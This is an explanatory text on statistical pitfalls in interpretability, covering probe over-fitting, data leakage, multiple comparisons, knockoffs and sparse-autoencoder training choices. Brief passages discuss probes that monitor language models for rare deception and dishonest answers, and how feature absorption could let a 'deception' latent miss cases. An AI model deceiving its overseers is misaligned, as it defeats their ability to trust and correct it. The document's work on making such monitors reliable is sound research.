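A probe can fit chance patterns even in balanced data, because an activation usually contains far more numbers than the dataset contains examples. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights. If a researcher labelled 100 of the model's activations by tossing a coin, some setting of those weights would reproduce all 100 labels.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem, from the 1960s, gives the exact limits. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into two classes. The number of divisions that a linear classifier through the origin can reproduce is

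C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the new point on either side, so one division becomes two. This happens for C(N, d−1) divisions, because forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension. In each of the other divisions, the new point can fall on only one side. So C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

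For four points in a plane, the formula gives 8 of the 16 divisions. When N is no larger than d, it gives all of them, and when N = 2d, it gives exactly half. A probe on 8,192-dimensional activations can therefore fit any labelling of up to 8,192 examples and half of all labellings of 16,384. The drop around that point is steep. By Orhan's approximation, the probe can still fit 99.9% of labellings of 16,000 examples, but fewer than 0.1% of labellings of 16,800. (An intercept adds one dimension, which makes no practical difference.)

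A perfect fit to the training set is also weak evidence that a probe will classify new examples correctly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if two classifiers that both fit the training set perfectly can disagree about it. For a randomly chosen separable labelling in 8,192 dimensions, his formula gives about 99% of new points as ambiguous after 16,384 training examples, and a third after 32,768. Probes on real concepts do better than this because real labels aren't random. Cover's calculation doesn't account for how examples of the same class cluster together, or for how training methods tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes.

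### Penalties

The first defence is to make an elaborate fit expensive. With labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, a regularised logistic regression minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises the large weights that the probe would need to fit individual examples through tiny differences between them. As λ grows, the direction of w approaches the difference between the class means, which is the direction the simplest probe uses.

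*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows that directions fitted to small samples can classify well and still differ considerably from each other. The experiment used 100 prompts, on 42 of which Llama 3.3 70B had mostly asked for clarification instead of answering. The researcher split the prompts into halves, used two methods to fit directions to each half, and tested each direction on the other half. Classifiers with a ridge penalty (the squared penalty above) reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91, and differences of means reached 0.89 and 0.96. Although the two methods scored similarly, the two ridge directions had a cosine of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the two differences of means.

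When there are few examples, the difference of means is safer than a fitted classifier for finding a direction to interpret or steer with. But only a fitted classifier can adjust its direction away from an overlapping confounder, so it may be the better choice once there are thousands of balanced examples.

### Splitting by source

The training score in this regime doesn't show whether the probe generalises, so the probe needs to be tested on examples it hasn't seen. A random split is often not enough, because datasets contain near-copies, such as multiple questions about one person, answers to one question, or passages from one document. If the probe has memorised a person from the training questions, it will do well on test questions about the same person.

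Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured the effect of this leakage on ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about each scientist. They trained a small neural network on Llama's activations to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.765 (0.730 in the paper's text) when all the questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when questions were split at random. The random version also used single held-out sets instead of five-fold cross-validation, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. A second detector, which removes keywords from the question and measures how the answer changes, rose only from 0.908 to 0.917, presumably because it had less about each person to memorise.

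How much leakage inflates a probe's score varies widely between datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests probes on 1,138 financial questions drawn from 278 documents, and finds that leakage between documents added at most 0.03 to the AUROC. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training data, but removing them left the AUROC at about 0.96. In one legal domain it fell from 0.909 to 0.731, though this drop is uncertain because only 31 cases remained. Splitting by source is worthwhile because it takes almost no extra work and nobody can tell in advance how much leakage will affect their dataset.

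Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired texts that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. When a random split put one text of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe gave the test text the label of its training counterpart. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when both texts of a pair were kept in the same set. A score well below chance can therefore come from leakage or from a reversed confounder.

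Duplicate examples aren't always visible in the text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes reached AUROCs close to 1 on a control comparison that should have contained no signal. Averaging activations over short or templated replies had produced identical vectors, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies of the same vector in different folds. Searching the activations for duplicates would catch this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that leakage between related rows had inflated an earlier paper's results on the same model. Its own experiments split the data by question, and the code checks that no question appears on both sides of the split.

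### Choosing the layer, and the interval around the score

A large language model has dozens of layers, and researchers usually don't know in advance which one suits a concept. Trying them all and reporting the best test score inflates the result, because some layers score well by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured this effect by shuffling the labels, so that there was nothing to learn, and retraining the probes for four models in four styles of medical text. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The best layer in each of the 16 combinations of model and style averaged about 0.56, and the highest reached 0.622. With real labels, the AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.77, so there is a real signal, but if those figures also come from the best layers, the fair baseline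 is nearer 0.56 than 0.49.

The remedy is to choose the layer, penalty and token position on validation data, then score the final choice once on a test set. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation can replace these fixed splits. An outer loop holds out a fifth of the sources for scoring, and an inner loop splits the rest again to make all the choices. Both loops must keep examples from the same group together, because leakage into the validation set can lead to choosing the wrong layer.

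*From Behavior to Mechanism* used nested cross-validation to choose the penalty and a permutation test, which reruns the fitting procedure on shuffled labels to measure the accuracy expected by chance. From layer 16 onwards, the real accuracy beat all 200 shuffled runs. This is strong evidence against chance, but it leaves other explanations open. A probe on a much smaller model, which had never produced the replies in question, still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 at the large model's best layer. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model represents that. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to confounders as well as to the concept, so a permutation test can detect an over-fitted feature but not a spurious one.

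The final score also needs a confidence interval. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.89, by a standard approximation that assumes independent examples. If the examples come in groups, the researcher should resample whole groups, as *Confidently Wrong* does with documents. Its 1,138 questions come from 278 documents, or about four per document. If questions from the same document were perfectly redundant, the true interval would be about twice as wide as one that treats every question as independent.

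A confidence interval covers only the variation that the researcher resampled. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a language model wrote training examples from five prompts for each of six test sets. Redrawing the examples from one prompt moved the probe's AUROC by a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.016, while changing the prompt moved it by 0.01 to 0.23. Four of the five prompts deliberately departed from the test set, so accidental changes in wording would probably matter less. Even so, an interval based on redrawing alone would have been far too narrow for some probes.

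### Control tasks and description length

Before probes became safety tools, linguists used them to test whether language models represent grammar. They worried that a flexible probe might itself learn the grammar from the labels, using the activations only to recognise the words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They then built a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

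| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Testing on held-out sentences could not have revealed the difference between the first two probes, because most words in the test sentences also occur in training. A probe can therefore use what it memorised about those words, which is a kind of leakage. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular regulariser for probes at the time, but neither it nor stopping training early consistently raised selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and using fewer training sentences could all raise selectivity, though only at some settings.

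Measuring selectivity can also change what we conclude about the network. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect how easily a probe can recognise individual words there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, and that the task is unlike language because a word such as "love" must keep the same tag whether it is used as a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations encode which word they came from, so a probe's success on the control task is partly due to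 information already in the activations.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so it takes about 0.01 bits when p = 0.99 and 1 bit when p = 0.5. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any model. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. A probe that learns a simple rule from a few examples gives a shorter total than one that must see every word first, which needs more bits for the early blocks.

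Description length can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy does not. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. On the next layer, accuracy was 91.9% on the random tags and 97.5% on the real ones, and the lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits, respectively. The lengths also changed little across ten probe settings.

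Most current probes predict one label for a whole passage, so researchers can't assign random tags to repeated words. They can still use a control that preserves whatever the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, which only a probe that recognises position can learn. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

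Shuffling labels within positions, topics or sources is a better control than shuffling them across the whole dataset. On a clean split, a fully shuffled control scores an AUROC of about 0.5, so it adds little information beyond the probe's own AUROC. The within-group shuffle preserves everything those groups predict, so only the probe's margin over it counts as evidence for the concept.

### Selecting among thousands of latents

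A researcher can also over-fit when searching a sparse autoencoder for the latent that matches a label, even without fitting a probe, because the search covers thousands of candidates.

Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 latents, none of them related to the label. If the researcher compares each latent's average activation in the two classes, about 819 will differ at p < 0.05. The largest z-score will be about 4 in absolute value, because a value that extreme occurs by chance about once in 16,000 tests. With n examples in each class, a z-score of 4 corresponds to a difference between the class means of 4√(2/n) standard deviations, which is 0.57 with 100 examples per class and 0.18 with 1,000. For normally distributed activations, a difference of 0.57 gives an AUROC of about 0.66, so the best latent would look like a modest but real feature.

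The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the limit becomes 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, which takes a z-score of 4.67. It keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false positives among the reported latents instead. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

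p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

and reports the first k latents, where q is the share of false discoveries to tolerate. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation.

To compare the rules, suppose that 200 of the 16,384 latents do respond to the label, each with a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and that there are 100 examples per class. These are the numbers to expect if the tests are independent:

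| Rule | Threshold for p | Real latents found | False latents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 188 | 809 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 10% | 0.0008 | 114 | 12 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.000003 | 26 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, four out of five reported latents are false positives. Bonferroni removes nearly all of these but misses 87% of the real latents, so it suits a researcher who wants to name a single latent and defend it. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first pass that later tests will narrow down. The choice matters less when the effects are large. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026), a genetics paper with 400 tests, Benjamini-Hochberg would have added one finding to those that passed Bonferroni.

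Latents are zero on most inputs, which breaks the assumptions behind standard significance tests, so a z-score means little for a latent that fired on three examples. A permutation test avoids this problem if it repeats the whole search over latents. It shuffles the labels, tests every latent again, records the largest statistic, and repeats this a thousand times. A latent whose statistic on the real labels exceeds 95% of those maxima is significant at the 5% level after correction for testing the whole dictionary. This correction also accounts for correlations between latents.

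The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can get. With 200 shuffles, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005. The probes in *From Behavior to Mechanism* covered 20 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value of 0.0025, and no layer could have passed, however strong the signal. Sixteen of the 20 layers reached the minimum, so those 16 would have easily passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

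Correcting for multiple comparisons does not stop selection from inflating effect sizes. In the example above, a latent passes Bonferroni only if its measured difference is at least 0.66, so latents with a true difference of 0.5 pass only when noise inflates the measurement. Those that pass have an average measured difference of 0.73. This selection bias is the "non-independence error" that Bennett and colleagues described. Measuring the chosen latent again on fresh data removes the bias, so the difference falls to about 0.5 for a real latent and about zero for one that passed by chance. If the researcher chooses one latent and one statistic before the second measurement, it is a single test and needs no correction.

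Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents on 7,063 prompts, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each task. They made all their later measurements on another 1,755 prompts.

### Knockoffs

Testing latents one at a time ignores the correlations between them. If one latent tracks sentiment and another tends to fire alongside it, both will correlate with the label. Knockoffs are a statistical method for testing whether a variable adds information about an outcome once all the others are known. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

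The autoencoder has 32,768 latents, too many for stable estimates from the available sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This selection doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the later test, but it can discard rarely active latents that matter.

The next step constructs an artificial counterpart for each latent, called a knockoff. The knockoffs must have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, so that swapping any latent with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The procedure builds them without using the labels, so they carry no information about sentiment beyond what the original latents provide.

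Enkhbayar then fitted a single logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. For latent j, the statistic is

Wⱼ = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds nothing, the regression has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The threshold τ is the smallest t for which

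(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave τ = 0.158 and 129 selected latents. So at most 11 latents had W ≤ −0.158, since 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it.

The 10% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, and any single run can exceed it, so Enkhbayar's suggested wording, that at most 10% of the 129 are false, is too strong. The average also depends on the knockoffs being faithful copies, and here they are only approximate. They come from a normal distribution with a matching covariance, while a latent's activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-ranked latents fires on only 5% of the inputs. A normal variable doesn't have this distribution, so the regression may distinguish latents from knockoffs for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The procedure is also random, and the paper reports only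 one seed. The only accuracy it reports, 77.4%, comes from the training data. Repeating the random draw and checking the 129 latents on new sentences would have made the result far more convincing.

The paper concludes that about 25% of the latents carry signal about the task and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The first claim is reasonable if the approximation holds, but the second does not follow, because a latent can carry signal and still go unselected. When two latents carry nearly the same information about sentiment, each adds little once the other is known, and the regression may drop either. Weak latents can also miss the threshold for lack of data. The average W of the unselected latents is slightly positive, at 0.011, which suggests that some of them do carry signal, since if all were noise, removing the large positive values would leave a negative average.

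Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative statistics, down to −0.445, as a sign that the latents capture misleading patterns. But under the method's logic, negative values arise by chance, which is why the threshold relies on them.

Even a faultless selection would show only that a latent has a conditional association with the label in these sentences, and that association could come from a quirk of the dataset that no other latent captures. The procedure never intervenes on the network, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance. An example from Guo and colleagues shows that the two can differ widely. When they asked Gemma 2 9B which language people speak in Turkey, removing the latent that their selection method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example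 after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often they do.

### When positives are scarce

All these safeguards need data, but someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and only three confirmed cases of deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this imbalance with spam emails on Gemma 2 9B and with dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark on Llama 3.3 70B.

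With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

The difference of means explains why extra negatives help and why the help is limited. Its noise variance is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. This sum is 0.4 with five of each and 0.2 with five positives and 1,750 negatives, the same as with ten of each. Adding negatives to a balanced set can therefore at most halve the variance, and with 100 positives there is little noise left to remove.

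Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write new positives from the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC on spam by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At 10 and 20 times the original number, most probes did worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text, but probes built on sparse autoencoder latents kept improving. Some of the synthetic emails were nearly alike, so they have to stay on the same side of any split as the real emails they came from.

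The gains from extra negatives are less certain than they look. Tyagi and Heimersheim report them for the five probe types with the highest AUROC, and choosing probes by the same score they report introduces the selection bias described above. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, using all the negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.031. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern model.

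Adding more negatives can't make up for a lack of variety among a few positives. Suppose there are 40 independent properties, each present in half of all texts. Any three positives will, by chance, all have or all lack about 10 of these properties, and a probe may learn any of those 10 instead of the intended feature. With ten positives, the expected number falls below 0.1. The first few additional positives therefore help far more than later ones, especially if they come from different situations.

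When positive examples are scarce, there are none to spare for choosing a layer or a regularization penalty. Tyagi and Heimersheim sensibly fixed both in advance for their main results, and a researcher could also tune them on a related concept with plentiful data. The test set still needs real positives. If a probe catches all five held-out positives, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

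## Training a sparse autoencoder: choices that change what it finds

A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so nobody can shuffle its labels or hold some of them back to check the result. Researchers usually judge it by how well it rebuilds the activations, measured as explained variance:

EV = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The hope is that an SAE can only rebuild activations from a handful of latents if those latents match the network's real features. This turns out to be wrong even for artificial data with known features.

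### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The team then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, matching the synthetic data. TopK keeps the k largest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so that the average is k per input. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation by itself.

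When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

The team then gave the features frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, since features in real networks have a long tail of rare ones. All four SAEs explained 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can miss the other 92% and still reconstruct fairly well.

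When all features were equally frequent, the likely reason for the failure is the dictionary's flexibility, not rare features. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 latents out of 3,200, so even a wrong dictionary usually has some combination that comes close to the activation. The same paper finds that partly random dictionaries also do well on real activations. The classical uniqueness condition holds for codes with 20 active features, because any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent. But the condition covers only exact reconstruction, and 0.67 is far from exact.

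This test is harsher than real use because it has only 100 dimensions, while language models have thousands. With 20 features active in so few dimensions, dozens of inactive features will align with an activation by chance about as strongly as a typical active one does. The test is easier in another way, because the artificial features fired independently and real ones don't. The team also tried a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. A TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE had almost equal explained variance on it (0.897 and 0.889), but the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.644 for TopK and 0.499 for JumpReLU. Explained variance can show that an SAE has failed, but a good value is weak evidence that its latents are real features.

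### The random seed

Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the seed. Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents first. Paulo and Belrose did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions (the rows of W, which determine when a latent fires) and once on the decoder directions (the columns of D, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction). They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

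By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The threshold is fairly lenient, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. But unrelated directions in such large spaces almost never reach 0.7, so the matches aren't luck.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its firing with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Yet the most similar latent in the SAE it was compared with had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 to it. A convincing description therefore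 doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent recurs:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a latent at cosine ≥ 0.7 to latent i) / 95

A latent counted as stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), and their descriptions were more often about word fragments. Removing unstable latents also damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed.

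Many unstable latents seem to come from an arbitrary choice of axes. If several features lie in one plane, an SAE can describe the plane with many different sets of directions, and the random seed determines which it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred in about a quarter of the runs, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs occupied nearly the same subspace. An unstable latent may therefore be an arbitrary direction within a real region of activation space, though the team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

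### Dictionary width

Choosing the number of latents involves a trade-off between two errors, absorption and hedging.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied what happens when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE can fire two latents on it, one for the word and one for the initial letter, or it can fire a single latent whose direction combines both features and keep the "starts with S" latent silent. If the features are perpendicular and have length 1, the total activation is 1 + 1 = 2 with two latents and √2 ≈ 1.41 with one. Both options reconstruct the model's activation perfectly, so a sparsity penalty favours the single latent.

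The paper reports an example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablating it after removing its S component had no significant effect.

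Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in wider and sparser dictionaries. It is hard to notice because the texts that activate a latent most strongly all fit its description, and the failures are among the texts that don't activate it. Someone monitoring a "deception" latent could miss a common type of deception that has its own latent.

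A dictionary that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an SAE without room for two correlated features will mix part of one into the latent for the other. Suppose an SAE has one latent to spare for restaurant reviews. Let f₁ be praise for the food and f₂ praise for the service, as perpendicular directions of length 1. With the firing probabilities from one of the paper's examples, 30% of reviews praise only the food, 10% praise both, and the rest praise neither. If the latent reads and writes along the direction

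d = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

then its error on an activation x is ‖x‖² − (d·x)², and the expected error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A pure food latent has θ = 0 and an error of 0.1. The error is smallest at tan 2θ = 2/3, where θ is about 17 degrees and the error is about 0.07. Training therefore produces a latent that responds to praise for the service 30% as strongly as to praise for the food. Someone reading its top examples would name it "praises the food", but it would be a spurious feature.

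When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing in only one of the paper's toy cases, where the features were positively correlated but each could also occur alone.

The team measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. One new latent fired on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that moved most along that latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets. Hedging fell steeply as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

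Widening a dictionary reduces hedging, but it worsens absorption and, as Paulo and Belrose found, lowers the overlap between seeds. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because a small inner dictionary has too few latents to cover the cases a general latent misses. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge more. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight in the training objective. When each level was weighted at about 0.75 of the next larger one, the SAEs did better on most measures than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. The team trained ten seeds for each setting, which is much more convincing than the usual single run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin compared four similar SAEs using three training seeds and found that, on several common metrics, a different SAE scored best with each seed.

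### The number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a low L0, the average number of active latents, makes the latents wrong. Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a preference between latents that are easier to read, when fewer are active, and better reconstruction, when more are.

The paper's main toy model has 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. An SAE trained on it with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true features, also restricted to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. Comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore lead someone to reject the correct SAE. Its error is higher because it has to leave out about six active features, while each latent in the trained SAE combines parts of several correlated features.

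Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a model with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct answer and set its L0 to 1.8, and it still learned mixtures of the features.

Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but it did less damage in the toy model, where many latents stayed correct. It is also easier to undo, so it is better to start high when the right L0 is unclear. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

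For real models, where nobody knows the true L0, the paper suggests measuring the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so mixing raises this average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes built on a few latents also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

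The curve can be flat over a wide range, so it is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since some latents seem to need a higher L0 than others. In *A is for Absorption*, the first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the early layers and 50 to 100 in the later layers.

Lower L0, however, goes with greater consistency between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share of a TopK SAE rose from 5.3% at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256, after a billion training tokens. A researcher who chose L0 to maximise stability would therefore choose a value in the range where *Sparse but Wrong* predicts mixing. This makes stability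 a poor guide to L0, though it is useful for comparing the latents of one SAE.

### Architecture

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared architectures on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. These are the results at an L0 of about 60:

| Type of SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on ‖z‖₁ | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
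| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct at several levels of sparsity. Of the methods compared, those that reconstruct better are less stable. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that SAEs trained from different seeds share more features when they use the older sparsity penalty than when they use TopK.

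The result was different when Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They generated the data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at once. The average cosine similarity between the true features and the matched latents was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the older type. Song and colleagues explain TopK's success with a uniqueness theorem. If two dictionaries both reconstruct the data exactly with k active latents, and no two codes with k active latents give the same activation, then the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents.

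The theorem doesn't settle the question for language models, where SAEs never reconstruct exactly and nobody knows the right k. It also requires data that cover enough combinations of features. Even for 16 latents with three active, the set of examples it uses has 940,800 members, and the experiment had 50,000. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's strong advantage in their synthetic test did not carry over to real activations, and concluded that it was an artefact of the simplified data.

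None of these architectures is clearly best. JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise in the table, with about a third as many unstable latents as TopK and nearly the same explained variance. In *Sparse but Wrong*, it tended to settle near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. But it was one of the three architectures that recovered almost nothing when Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common. Architecture probably matters less than avoiding a very low L0.

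### The training text

An SAE learns from the activations that its training text produces, so the text determines which features are common enough to learn. In the long-tailed experiment, the SAEs missed nearly all the rare features. A feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens of web text but once in 100 tokens of medical notes could easily get its own latent in an SAE trained on the notes but not in one trained on the web text, even though the network is the same.

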